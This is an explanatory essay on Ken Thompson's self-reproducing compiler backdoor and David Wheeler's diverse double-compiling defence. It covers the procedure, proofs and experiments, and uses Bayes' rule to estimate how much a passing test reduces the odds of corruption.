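# How strong is a verification test when the component it relies on is unproven?

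## Why some tests rest on a component nobody has proved

A verification test passes or fails a thing on one stated property, such as whether a bag of flour weighs a kilogram or whether a program matches its published design. Most such tests rely on other things working correctly, as weighing relies on the scale and a software check relies on the programs that carry it out. A trusted component is a part whose correct behaviour the test assumes rather than establishes. A test's trusted base is all of its trusted components, which for a software check include the hardware, the operating system and the tool that compares two files. If nobody has proved the trusted base correct, a pass is worth less than it would otherwise be, and the reduction can be partly quantified.

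Compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into something a computer can run, are an unusually clear example of the problem. An attacker can corrupt a compiler in a way that no reading of its code will reveal. David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) gave the first detailed account of a test for this corruption, called diverse double-compiling (DDC). Wheeler had presented the paper at a conference in December 2005, and Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in 1998. DDC rebuilds the suspect compiler using a second, different compiler and checks that the result is bit-for-bit the same. Usually nobody has proved the second compiler correct either.

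### Source code, executables and compilers

Programmers write source code, which is readable text in a language such as C. A compiler translates it into an executable (also called a binary), a long sequence of machine instructions that the processor runs and hardly anyone reads. Security reviewers mostly read the source code and assume that the executable does what the source describes.

But a compiler is also a program, so something has to compile its source code. This is usually an earlier version of the same compiler, because people who write a C compiler tend to write it in C. The first version has to be compiled with some other tool, but after that each release can compile the next. Self-compilation can also make the compiler faster. Wheeler points out in his 2009 doctoral dissertation that if a supplier compiles the new source twice, using the newly built compiler the second time, the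 compiler it ships benefits from its own latest speed improvements.

An executable can therefore carry information that has disappeared from its source. Ken Thompson (1984) gives a harmless example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the printed text of his Turing Award lecture. C programmers write unprintable characters as a backslash and a letter. Suppose the compiler's maintainer wants to add `\v` for the vertical tab, character number 11. The natural way is to add a line of source code that replaces `\v` in the compiler's input with `'\v'`, but the existing compiler rejects that line because `\v` is not yet legal C. So the maintainer writes the number 11 instead, compiles, installs the new executable, and then changes the 11 in the source to `'\v'`. The new executable accepts this and produces 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later version of the compiler inherits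 it.

### A corruption that outlives its source code

Malicious code can take the same route. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the danger in 1974, after examining Multics, a shared operating system, for the US Air Force. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) recounts how they had shown that an intruder could patch the system's executable files to leave a hidden way back in, a "trap door". Customers could remove such patches by recompiling everything from source, and the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to supply the source code for that purpose. But the compiler for PL/I, the language Multics was written in, was itself a PL/I program. A trap door in the compiler could survive by recognising when the compiler was compiling itself, and could plant others in the operating system during compilation, so recompiling would restore them.

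Karger and Schell only suggested the compiler attack. They planted a deliberately harmless trap door in an ordinary Multics routine on a development machine at MIT. Honeywell unknowingly distributed it to the Pentagon, and nobody found it until roughly a year after they published their findings, even though the text contained a hint. The incident is substantial evidence about quality control in the 1970s, but it isn't direct evidence about compilers.

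Thompson built the compiler version. In his lecture, he credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which Karger and Schell identify as theirs. Russ Cox obtained the code from Thompson and ran it in an emulator. In *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), he dates the code to June 1975 at the latest, eight years before the lecture.

Hidden code of this sort has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what the code then does. Thompson used two pairs. One trigger matched the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and its payload made `login` accept an extra password that Thompson knew. On its own this would not have lasted, since anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen it. The other trigger matched the source of the compiler itself, and its payload put both pairs into whatever compiler came out. Thompson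 describes the sequence roughly as follows:

1. The attacker adds both pairs to the compiler's source code and compiles it with the normal compiler.
2. The attacker installs the resulting executable as the official compiler.
3. The attacker deletes the additions, so that the source code is clean again.
4. Somebody recompiles the clean source with the official compiler. The hidden code matches the compiler's source and writes both pairs into the new executable.
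5. Somebody compiles `login`, also from clean source, and gets a version with the extra password.

Step 4 can repeat forever if the payload can reproduce its own text. Thompson opens his lecture with a programming exercise that shows how to do this. Cox counted only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script in total. In his emulator, the honest compiler was 10,724 bytes and the corrupt one was 12,918. When the corrupt compiler compiled the honest source, the result was again 12,918 bytes.

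After step 3, a reviewer can study every line of source for the compiler and for `login` and find nothing wrong, because the corruption exists only in the executable. Reading the executable is possible in principle, but Wheeler considers it impractical for something as large and fast-changing as a compiler. The tools for reading it are also programs that can be corrupted. Thompson's demonstration altered the disassembler, which turns machine instructions back into readable text, so that it would not show the additions.

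Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler, and according to Wheeler they never detected the attack. But in the history that Cox pieced together from several public accounts, a bug made the compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself. The group saw that something was wrong and eventually stopped the attack from reproducing itself, which left them with a clean compiler. Thompson recalled in 2023 that they did this without learning what the attack was. Whether or not the group understood the attack, it ended because the attacker made a mistake that a more careful one would not have made.

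For twenty years, most people in the field thought the attack could not be countered. Bruce Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, wrote that "everyone knows that there's no defense", which was why Wheeler's paper interested him. Attackers have since targeted compilers in practice. Wheeler cites the Induc virus of 2009, which modified installations of the Delphi compiler so that every program they compiled was infected.

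### Every check needs a checker

Wheeler considers several obvious remedies and finds that they still leave users relying on an unproven component. A tool could compare each executable with its source, but it would be about as complicated as a compiler. Users could insist on receiving only source code and compile it themselves, but they would then depend on the compiler they already have. They could switch to languages that an interpreter runs directly from source, but the interpreter itself ultimately runs as machine code. A program that monitors for bad behaviour might itself be corrupt. Thompson remarked that he could equally well have tampered with an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode, and that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels.

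A pass shows only that the claim holds if the trusted base is sound. We can test the trusted base too, but that test will have its own trusted base, and the chain ends only where somebody relies on a component without checking it further. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. Wheeler, however, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls it a waste of time to complain about the need for trust itself, since nobody grows all their own food either. He thought the real problem was that nobody had a practical way to independently verify what they depended on.

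The conditional statement can be quite secure. Wheeler formally proves that a compiler that passes DDC corresponds to its source code, given a stated list of assumptions. The proof cannot show that those assumptions hold for a particular machine at a particular time. An attacker who wants a corrupt compiler to pass therefore has to make one of them false, and the soundness of the trusted base is the obvious target.

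The words *trusted*, *trustworthy* and *proven*, often used interchangeably, have different meanings here. A component is *trusted* if a test relies on it, whether or not it deserves that reliance. It is *trustworthy* if the evidence justifies relying on it. It is *proven* if a formal proof shows that it behaves correctly. Wheeler imagines an attacker who develops a useful program over years in the hope of becoming a "trusted (but not trustworthy)" supplier.

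Even a proven component has been proven only within limits. The CompCert compiler translates a large subset of C into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, and its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the output means the same as the input. The proof doesn't cover the step from assembly code to executable, which needs a separate argument. So does the claim that the program now running is the one the proof was about, as Wheeler also insists.

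By "trusted", Wheeler means something closer to "trustworthy for this one job". He requires a reason to believe that the second compiler has no triggers and payloads that would affect the test's result. The compiler may be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect that result. The danger is therefore limited to shared subversion, in which the trusted component has the same corruption as the thing tested and the test wrongly passes.

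### Proof in the legal sense

One way to deal with shared subversion is to prove the second compiler and its whole environment correct. Wheeler allows for this but notes that such proofs are difficult even for simple languages. Without one, he writes, a pass "is not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one". He does not develop the comparison, but he probably means that a pass is evidence, which can be strong enough to act on without ruling out error, much as a court can reach a verdict without certainty.

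He offers two ways to strengthen the evidence. One is to choose a trusted compiler and environment so different from the compiler under test that the same corruption is unlikely to be in both. The other is to repeat the test with several different trusted compilers, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. He says these methods can make the test "as strong as you wish", and that a defender can easily make a successful evasion "extremely unlikely".

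Both remedies surely help, but how much is unclear, because the paper attaches no figure to "extremely unlikely" and gives no method for estimating one. Two compilers that look different may share much of their history, and five tests with a common weakness may provide little more evidence than one. Judging a legal sort of proof requires some way to say how much a given piece of evidence should change an opinion.

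### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard tool is Bayes' rule, and its most convenient version uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 95% is odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Call the claim H and the test result E. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, written out,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

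P(H | E) means the probability of H given that E has happened. The prior is the probability of the claim before taking the result into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio, the last bracket, is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The formula comes from writing the ordinary Bayes' rule for H and for not-H, then dividing the first by the second, which cancels the overall probability of E.

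A shopkeeper can check banknotes with a detector pen, which leaves a dark mark on ordinary paper, because it contains starch, and hardly any mark on banknote paper. In an invented example, 1 note in 20 is forged, 99% of genuine notes pass, and 10% of forgeries also pass because they are on starch-free paper. The prior odds that a note is genuine are 19 to 1, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9. After a pass, the posterior odds are 19 × 9.9, or about 188 to 1, so the chance that the note is forged drops from 5% to about 0.5%.

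Counting the notes gives the same answer. Of 2,000 notes, 1,900 are genuine and 100 are forged. The test passes 1,881 genuine notes and 10 forgeries. It fails 19 genuine notes and 90 forgeries, so about one in six of the notes that fail is genuine.

The prior odds matter as much as the pen's accuracy. If half the notes in the till were forged, the prior odds would be 1 to 1, and the same pass would leave odds of only 9.9 to 1 that a note was genuine, or a 9% chance that it was forged.

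To make a pass much stronger evidence, the pen would have to let fewer forgeries through. Halving the number that pass would double the likelihood ratio, while passing every genuine note would raise it only from 9.9 to 10. A second stroke of the same pen would not reduce the number of forgeries that pass, because a forgery on starch-free paper will pass both times.

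## Running the test: what a pass shows and what a failure shows

A detector pen gives its answer in one stroke. DDC takes two compilations and a comparison, and its results need more interpretation than a mark on a banknote. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives each file in the procedure a symbol:

- cA is the compiler under test, the executable whose match with its source code is in question.
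- sA is the source code from which somebody supposedly made cA.
- cP is the parent, the compiler that supposedly turned sA into cA. It is often an older version of the same compiler.
- sP is the parent's source code.
- cT is the trusted compiler, which has to be able to compile sP.

### The procedure

The tester takes four steps:

1. Repeat the process that supposedly produced cA, and check that cA comes out again. This is the regeneration check.
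2. Compile sP with cT. The result is an executable called stage1.
3. Run stage1 and use it to compile sA. The result is stage2.
4. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

If compile(s, c) stands for the executable that compiler c makes from source code s, then:

stage1 = compile(sP, cT)

stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)

The compiler under test passes if stage2 = cA.

The regeneration check works like the control in an experiment. If the supplier's own process doesn't reproduce cA, some setting is out of the tester's control, and the tester can't expect a more complicated process to do better. Wheeler found that this happens often, because many organisations don't record everything that went into a build. Passing the check is little evidence of security, though, since a corrupt compiler can reproduce itself too, as Thompson's did.

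The security comes from the two compilations that follow. The tester runs neither cA nor cP in them, so code hidden in those two files cannot affect stage2.

When a supplier compiles a compiler twice to make it faster, the compiler is its own parent, so sP and sA are the same source code and the tester has only one program to review. Wheeler's 2005 paper covered only this case. The dissertation extends the method to any parent, which also handles compilers that build each other, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java.

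The trusted compiler only has to compile one program correctly, and it can be slow. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer used this in *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) to test the 2018 release of the OCaml compiler, which is itself written in OCaml. They wrote a simple OCaml interpreter in a small subset of OCaml, and a compiler for that subset in a different language, Scheme. The final version took one person about two months. In one measured build, the official compiler ran 27,500 times slower through their interpreter than in its normal compiled form. The whole process still finished in under four hours, and the result matched the official executable bit for bit.

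### Why different compilers can lead to the same file

Wheeler says that both of his main publications answer the objection that stage2 could never match cA, but that people somehow still miss the answer. The objection arises naturally because two compilers almost never turn the same source code into the same executable. They choose different machine instructions and may even produce code for different kinds of processor.

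The answer is that DDC compares files one step later. Take a C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two good compilers will turn it into two different files, but both files print 4. In DDC the program is the parent compiler, and what it "prints" is another compiler:

| | Supplier's route | Tester's route |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler that compiles sP | An earlier compiler, the "grandparent" | cT |
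| Result | cP | stage1, with different bytes but the same behaviour |
| Output when that result compiles sA | cA | stage2, with the same bytes as cA |

The two compilers may target different processors. Suppose the compiler under test is its own parent and produces code for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, while cT produces code for the Motorola 68000. Then stage1 runs only on a 68000 machine, but it produces x86 code because its source code specifies x86 output.

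A misprint in the 2005 paper may have added to the confusion. One sentence also requires the result of the first compilation to be identical to the compiler under test. Wheeler has since pointed out that the sentence should have referred to the copy from the regeneration check.

The argument requires sP to be deterministic and portable when it compiles sA. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. A portable one does so regardless of which correct compiler built it or which machine runs it. Wheeler illustrates the limits with a C program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result. Given 5, every correctly compiled version prints 6. Given 2,147,483,648, different versions may print different things, because the C standard only guarantees that this type of variable can hold numbers of up to 16 bits. DDC can tolerate such differences because the parent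 has to behave consistently on only one input, sA.

### The three proofs

The dissertation contains three formal proofs, which a theorem-proving program found and a second program checked.

Proof 1 is about passes. It defines an executable as corresponding exactly to its source code if it does nothing more, nothing less and nothing different from what the source specifies. The claim is that if stage2 = cA, then cA corresponds exactly to sA. The reasoning is short:

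1. Assume that cT translates sP accurately. Then stage1 does exactly what sP specifies.
2. Assume also that sP specifies a compiler that translates sA accurately. Then stage1 translates sA accurately, so stage2 corresponds exactly to sA.
3. If cA is the same as stage2, bit for bit, then cA corresponds exactly to sA too.

If cA matches stage2 bit for bit, it is as good as stage2, no matter how it was made and even if nobody trusts its supplier.

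An honest cA can still differ from stage2, for example because somebody added unused data to the end of the file, or because the supplier compiled sA with a different honest compiler. So Proof 1 alone would hold even if no compiler ever passed the test.

Proof 2 rules this out by showing that stage2 and cA are always identical under what Wheeler calls "normal conditions". The main conditions are that the supplier made cA by compiling sA with cP, that cP corresponds exactly to sP, that sP is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA, and that cT translates sP accurately. So if stage2 and cA differ, at least one of the normal conditions is false.

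Proof 2 doesn't require sP to be a good compiler. If sP has a bug that garbles part of sA, the supplier's and tester's routes produce the same garbled file, and the compiler passes. This pass is misleading about sA because the second assumption of Proof 1 is false, but anyone can look for the bug in the text of sP.

Proof 3 deals with the condition that cP corresponds to sP. This is hard to confirm directly, because cP is another executable that nobody can easily read. But if a grandparent compiler, cGP, made cP by translating sP accurately, then cP corresponds to sP. An assumption is still needed, but it is now about an earlier compiler and may be easier to support.

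### Checked assumptions and trusted ones

Testers can check some of these assumptions and have to take others on trust. Some matter only for interpreting a failure.

| Assumption | Needed to interpret | Status |
|---|---|---|
| cT translates sP accurately | Passes and failures | Trusted |
| The machines and operating systems that run DDC don't interfere with it | Passes and failures | Trusted |
| The comparison tool works correctly, on genuine copies of the files | Passes and failures | Trusted |
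| The tester carried out both compilations as described | Passes and failures | Trusted, but build records allow some checking |
| sP specifies a compiler that translates sA accurately | Passes | Checkable by reviewing and testing sP |
| sP is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA | Failures | Partly checked by the regeneration check |
| The supplier made cA by compiling sA with cP | Failures | In question; a failure may mean that it is false |
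| cP corresponds exactly to sP | Failures | In question; Proof 3 derives it from claims about cGP |

DDC doesn't test the items marked as trusted, but a match makes some faults in them less likely. An ordinary bug in cT that affected stage1's behaviour would probably change stage2 and produce a mismatch. To go unnoticed, a fault in cT has to reproduce the exact bits in cA, which is hard to imagine without shared subversion.

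Tampering with the comparison would also go unnoticed. An attacker who controlled the tester's machine could let DDC finish and then replace stage2 with a copy of cA. A corrupt operating system could give the comparison tool a clean copy of the compiler while running a different one. Wheeler suggests shutting down the suspect system and reading the file directly from its disk. The tester could also treat the operating system as part of the compiler under test, but would then need its source code as well.

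In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list thread named after the dissertation, Gadi Evron objected that the method is "an endless process of trust" because the tester now relies on the second system. That system may be no better than the first, but an attacker now has to corrupt both in matching ways.

A match still depends on the second system, so Courant and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a match proves the absence of an attack. Their alternative route to the OCaml compiler began with existing executables of GCC, the GNU project's widely used compiler, and Guile, an implementation of Scheme. Their proof holds if those two programs and the machine they ran on did not compromise the OCaml compiler.

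### What a pass leaves open

Even with a perfect trusted base, a pass only shows that the executable matches the source code. If the source code contains a back door or an ordinary mistake, so does the executable, and the compiler still passes. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2. In 2016 people discovered that it was inserting telemetry calls, which report on a program's use, into the programs it compiled. Microsoft had not documented this well. DDC would not typically detect this, because the compiler was doing what its developers had written it to do.

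A pass lets reviewers look for problems in the source code, which is much easier to read than machine instructions. They still have to do that review, and clever attackers can make malicious source code look innocent. Programmers hold contests in this, such as the Underhanded C Contest. Wheeler notes that simple measures defeat many of the published tricks. For example, automatically reformatting the code exposes instructions disguised as comments or pushed off the side of the screen.

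Reviewers have to read sP as well as sA. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which somebody slips malicious code into the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from version 3. If the supplier used version 2 to compile version 3, the executable of version 3 may be corrupt although its source is clean. If a tester then applies DDC to version 3, with the source of version 2 as sP, the trusted compiler will translate the malicious code into stage1. Stage1 will then corrupt stage2 in the same way that version 2 corrupted cA, so stage2 and cA will match. This doesn't contradict Proof 1, which assumes that sP specifies a compiler that translates sA accurately, but only somebody who reads sP will know that the assumption is false here.

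Finally, a pass applies only to the executable that was tested. An attacker can distribute a different one under the same name and version number. Wheeler therefore proposes publishing cryptographic hashes of both the executable and the source code that passed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.

### A corrupt compiler that regenerates itself

DDC has caught a compiler that Wheeler already knew to be corrupt. Wolfgang Goerigk, who studied compiler verification, had written two small compilers for a Lisp-like language, one correct and one malicious. Wheeler adapted them to Common Lisp, a more widely available dialect, and compared their behaviour.

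The two compilers produced identical output for an ordinary program that calculated factorials. When Wheeler gave each of them the correct compiler's source code, each reproduced its own executable, so the malicious one passed the regeneration check. They differed on a stand-in for a login program that only returned the phrase "This is the CORRECT login", where the malicious compiler changed "CORRECT" to "INCORRECT".

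Wheeler then applied DDC to the correct source code, using clisp, a standard Common Lisp system, as the trusted compiler. The resulting stage2 was identical to the correct compiler's executable but different from the malicious one. A listing of the differences immediately revealed the attack. In one place, 8 lines in stage2 corresponded to 277 lines in the malicious executable. The additional lines contained a copy of the login program's source code, several copies of the compiler's source code, and instructions to check whether the compiler's input matched either program. The proofs' assumption that cA was compiled from sA was false for the malicious executable, which came from different source code.

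This was an easy case because Wheeler knew in advance which compiler was malicious, the attack was not designed to evade DDC, and he had no reason to think that clisp contained anything similar. Unlike most compilers' executables, these were also human-readable. The experiment shows that DDC can detect an attack that the regeneration check misses, but we cannot estimate from one success under these conditions how often DDC would detect a more careful attacker.

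### A mismatch without an attack

Wheeler's 2005 paper presented the first public demonstration of DDC, on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), a small compiler by Fabrice Bellard. Wheeler used GCC to compile tcc version 0.9.20, then worked his way up to version 0.9.22. He then took the position of a user who has only the final executable and its source code and wants to know whether they match.

GCC was also the trusted compiler, so both routes began with it, and the test could not have detected a corruption that GCC itself had inserted into tcc. The experiment demonstrates the procedure well, but it isn't independent evidence that this copy of tcc was clean.

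The new tcc passed the regeneration check. But when Wheeler ran DDC, stage2 did not match. After much effort, he traced the difference to two causes, neither malicious.

One was a bug in how tcc handled negative numbers. An x86 instruction can store a constant in one byte instead of four if it lies between −128 and 127. tcc checks this by cutting the number down to its last byte, expanding that byte to full length, and comparing the result with the original. For a negative number, the expansion has to fill the new bytes with copies of the sign bit (sign extension). In hexadecimal, −36 is `FFFFFFDC`. Its last byte, `DC`, should expand to `FFFFFFDC`, so one byte is enough. But tcc 0.9.22 compiled this check incorrectly. In a tcc that had compiled itself, `DC` became `000000DC`, which didn't equal the original, so the compiler used four bytes. The tcc compiled by GCC performed the check correctly.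 The self-compiled tcc therefore wrote 6-byte instructions where the GCC-compiled one wrote 3-byte instructions with the same effect.

The other cause was leftover data. In tcc, a type of number called a "long double" uses 10 bytes but occupies 12. The source code never set the last two, so they kept whatever was already in memory. When storing the number zero, the version of tcc compiled by GCC wrote eleven zero bytes followed by `c9`, while the version compiled by tcc wrote twelve zero bytes. Programs ignore the two extra bytes, so this affected only the comparison.

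Wheeler later matched each cause with an assumption. The sign-extension bug meant that the grandparent compiler, an earlier tcc, had not translated sP accurately. The executable did depart from its source code, although harmlessly, so the mismatch wasn't really a false alarm. Tcc had miscompiled tcc, which resembles the self-reproducing bugs that Courant and colleagues list, along with back doors and builds that don't repeat exactly, as possible explanations for a mismatch. Compiler writers had told them of two such bugs, one in a small version of Scheme and one in an early version of Caml, OCaml's predecessor. The leftover bytes meant that sP was not deterministic and portable.

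Wheeler made a small change to the source code for each problem and ran everything again. This time the files were identical, but he had tested a slightly different compiler from the one Bellard released. To cover the original, he treated the released version as a later edit of the patched one. He read that edit, saw nothing in it that could act as a trigger or a payload, and compiled the released source code with the compiler he had just verified.

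### Working out which assumption is false

Before he had traced the causes, all that Wheeler knew was that the files differed. Proof 2 has nine assumptions, counting definitions, and its logical form is:

(A1 and A2 and ... and A9) → match

If there is no match, what follows is:

not A1, or not A2, or ... or not A9

The proof doesn't help in choosing between these. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as those about the instruments, and if it turns out wrong, the hypothesis or any of those assumptions could be to blame. For DDC, the hypothesis is that nobody has tampered with the compiler, and the other assumptions concern things like leftover bytes.

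A failure doesn't show which assumption is false, but further investigation usually can. The easiest step is to compile the same source code twice in the same environment. If the results differ, the compilation isn't deterministic. Wheeler notes that the compiler may use random numbers, its parallel tasks may finish in a different order each time, or its output may depend on where it stored data in memory, as Jim Roskind reported for some versions of the Java compiler javac. Many file formats also include the time of compilation. For tcc's supporting library, Wheeler avoided this problem by comparing the files before the step that adds the time. A folder name can also end up in an executable, as it did when he tested GCC.

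Repetition won't expose something that stays constant in one setting but changes in another. That is why the regeneration check didn't reveal the leftover bytes in tcc. The next step is therefore to examine the differences directly. This was quick for the Lisp compilers but slow for tcc, where Wheeler had to work backwards from individual machine instructions. Better tools have appeared since then, including diffoscope, a comparison program from the Reproducible Builds project that Wheeler wishes he'd had.

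Changing one component at a time can narrow down the cause of a mismatch. Suppose a tester repeats DDC with an unrelated trusted compiler. If both runs give the same stage2, and it still differs from cA, the problem probably lies in how cA was made, because otherwise both trusted compilers would have to be wrong in exactly the same way. If the runs give different results, the more likely explanations are a fault in one of the trusted compilers or non-portable source code. A related method, which Wheeler credits to Aaron Hatcher, starts from a compiler that passes. The tester rewrites parts of sP in ways that shouldn't change its meaning. If a rewrite causes a mismatch, the source code was relying on something the language's specification doesn't guarantee.

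The last step is to repair the suspected cause and run the test again, because finding one innocent cause doesn't rule out others. If Wheeler had stopped after finding the sign-extension bug, he would have missed the leftover bytes, and he could have missed a back door in the same way. Only an exact match after the repairs showed that the two causes explained every difference.

Fixing the source code and still requiring identical files keeps the test just as strict. Counting files as matching when the remaining differences look harmless weakens it, because an attacker could hide something in the bytes the tester ignores. Wheeler allows this looser comparison in principle, but he warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an adversary may have designed it to look that way.

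### Why oversensitivity makes a pass worth more

A test that fails because of two bytes no program ever uses is better for somebody who wants to rely on a pass, even though it may seem badly designed.

In the banknote example, the detector pen passed 99% of genuine notes and 10% of forgeries, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was 9.9. Suppose a stricter pen passes only 50% of genuine notes and 1% of forgeries. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.50 / 0.01 = 50, so a pass is about five times as strong as evidence that a note is genuine, even though the pen rejects half of genuine notes.

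A failure, however, is now much weaker evidence of forgery. With the original pen, a forgery was 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 times as likely to fail as a genuine note. With the fussy pen, it is only 0.99 / 0.50 ≈ 2 times as likely. If 1 note in 20 is forged, the odds are still 9.6 to 1 that a note that fails the fussy pen is genuine.

Wheeler describes DDC as extremely sensitive to even very minor deviations, and the tcc mismatches support this. An honest compiler can easily fail, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but not yet a reason to accuse anyone. A corrupt compiler will have trouble passing, because the attacker must also have corrupted cT in a way that makes stage2 contain the same malicious instructions as cA, in the same places, bit for bit. If the attacker's two back doors differ by a single instruction, or if two attackers have corrupted the two compilers separately, the files won't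 match.

The test's sensitivity does not protect against an attacker who plants exactly the same corruption in both compilers, or who controls the machine that compares the files. Nobody has measured how often corrupt compilers pass. Wheeler demonstrated the test on four compilers, and only the malicious Lisp compiler was corrupt by design, so the main reason to expect a low rate is that an exact match would be hard to produce.

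## Working out how much one pass is worth

The masking probability, m, is the chance that a corrupt compiler passes DDC because the trusted base hides the corruption. A tester who can estimate m and two other probabilities can calculate how likely a compiler that passed is to be corrupt.

### The four cases

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only one corruption is possible, a particular back door, and that everything in the trusted base except the trusted compiler works correctly. The compiler under test either has the back door or is clean. The trusted compiler is either clean or has the same corruption, in which case it puts a bit-for-bit identical back door into stage2.

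In an invented example, the tester makes three estimates before running the test:

- There is a 1% chance that the compiler under test is corrupt. This is the prior.
- If the compiler under test is corrupt, there is a 5% chance that the trusted compiler carries the same corruption. This is m.
- If the compiler under test is clean, there is still a 0.2% chance that the trusted compiler carries that corruption. For instance, an attacker might have prepared the trusted compiler but failed to get into the compiler under test.

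In a million situations like this, the four combinations would come up about this often:

| Compiler under test | Trusted compiler | Result | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Pass | 988,020 |
| Clean | Corrupt | Fail | 1,980 |
| Corrupt | Clean | Fail | 9,500 |
| Corrupt | Corrupt in the same way | Pass | 500 |

If only the trusted compiler is corrupt, stage2 contains a back door that the compiler under test lacks, so the files differ. If only the compiler under test is corrupt, stage2 is clean, so the files still differ. The files match only if both compilers are clean or both have the same corruption.

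People often forget the 500 cases in the bottom row. In LWN's *Comments on "Bootstrappable builds"* (2021), a discussion among readers of a Linux news site, one commenter wrote that if two routes to GCC end in the same binary, either both have the same back door or neither has one. Another wrote, less accurately, that a match means the attack isn't present.

### From the cases to a formula

The claim to evaluate is that the compiler under test is corrupt, and the evidence is a pass. Bayes' rule in odds form needs the probability of a pass if the claim is true and the probability of a pass if it is false. A corrupt compiler passes only if the trusted compiler has the same corruption, which has probability m. A clean compiler passes only if the trusted compiler is clean too. So:

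posterior odds of corruption = prior odds × m / P(trusted compiler clean, given tested compiler clean)

A 1% prior is odds of 1 to 99, and the trusted compiler has a 99.8% chance of being clean if the tested one is. In the example, then:

posterior odds = (1/99) × (0.05 / 0.998) ≈ 0.0005

One pass lowers the chance that the compiler is corrupt from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. The table gives the same result, since 500 of the 988,520 passes come from corrupt compilers.

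A good test here has a small likelihood ratio, because the claim is that something is wrong. In the banknote example, a good test had a large ratio because the claim was that a note was genuine. The ratio in this example is about 0.05, so a pass cuts the odds of corruption to about a twentieth of what they were.

The formula assumes that two clean compilers always produce a match, which wasn't true of tcc until Wheeler fixed two innocent problems. Suppose leftover bytes spoil 30% of the comparisons that would otherwise match, whether or not the compilers are corrupt. Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are then multiplied by 0.7, which cancels out, so passes become rarer but each is worth as much as before. The strictness of an exact comparison helps only because it makes m smaller.

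A pass is also evidence about the trusted compiler. Before the test, that compiler carried the corruption in 2,480 cases per million, or about 1 in 400. After a pass, the only such cases left are the 500 in which both compilers are corrupt, so the chance that it is corrupt is again about 1 in 2,000. The chance is the same for both compilers because a pass rules out every case in which only one is corrupt.

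In practice, m has to cover the whole trusted base. If the compiler under test is corrupt, the attacker might also control the machine that compares the files. If there is a 2% chance of this, in addition to the 5% chance of a matching corruption in the trusted compiler, m could be as high as 7%, and the posterior would be about 1 in 1,400.

### Why m is a conditional probability

The example contains two figures for the trusted compiler, 5% and 0.2%, and it is easy to use the wrong one. A tester might consider the trusted compiler by itself, decide that it has only a 0.2% chance of containing the back door, and conclude that it has only a 0.2% chance of hiding one. The calculation would then be:

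posterior odds = (1/99) × (0.002 / 0.998) ≈ 0.00002

This is about 1 in 49,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, so the tester would underestimate the risk by a factor of 25.

The 0.2% is the wrong figure because it applies when the compiler under test is clean, and the test can miss a corruption only when that compiler is corrupt. Your neighbour's lights are very unlikely to have failed on an ordinary evening, but much more likely if yours have just failed, because a power cut would affect both houses. In the same way, if one compiler is corrupt, somebody had the skill, access and motive to corrupt it, and may well have corrupted another. Controlling one widely used compiler also makes it easier to break into the computers used to develop others. An attacker who has heard of DDC has a further reason to corrupt a second compiler.

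There is also reason to think m is well below 100%. Wheeler argues that subverting several compilers is much harder than subverting one, especially because the defender can choose the trusted compiler after the attack, so the attacker has to guess which compilers to subvert.

A tester can make m easier to estimate by splitting it into steps. For example, suppose that 1 in 10 attackers who corrupt this compiler also corrupt others, and that half of those attackers corrupt the one the tester chose and give it a perfectly matching back door. Then m is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Both figures are guesses, but people can test them against evidence of what attackers do.

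Separate estimates for the two compilers aren't enough to determine m. The philosopher John Pollock gives a general example in *Probable Probabilities*. If P has a probability of 0.7 and Q has a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. In the running example, suppose a tester knew only that 1% of compilers under test and 0.248% of trusted compilers had the back door. Consistent with those figures, m could be zero, if no corrupt trusted compiler was ever paired with a corrupt compiler under test. It could also be 24.8%, if every corrupt trusted compiler was paired with a corrupt compiler under test, and the posterior would then be about 1 in 400.

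By contrast, the 0.2% hardly affects the answer when it is used in the right place in the calculation. Raising it to 5%, a 25-fold increase, changes the posterior only from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,900. Raising m by the same factor would change the odds by a factor of 25, so a tester with limited time should spend it on m.

### A check that a corrupt compiler also passes

The regeneration check relies on the compiler it examines, so its m is close to 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and a compiler with a 1% chance of being corrupt before the check still has about a 1% chance after passing it, even if it passes a hundred times.

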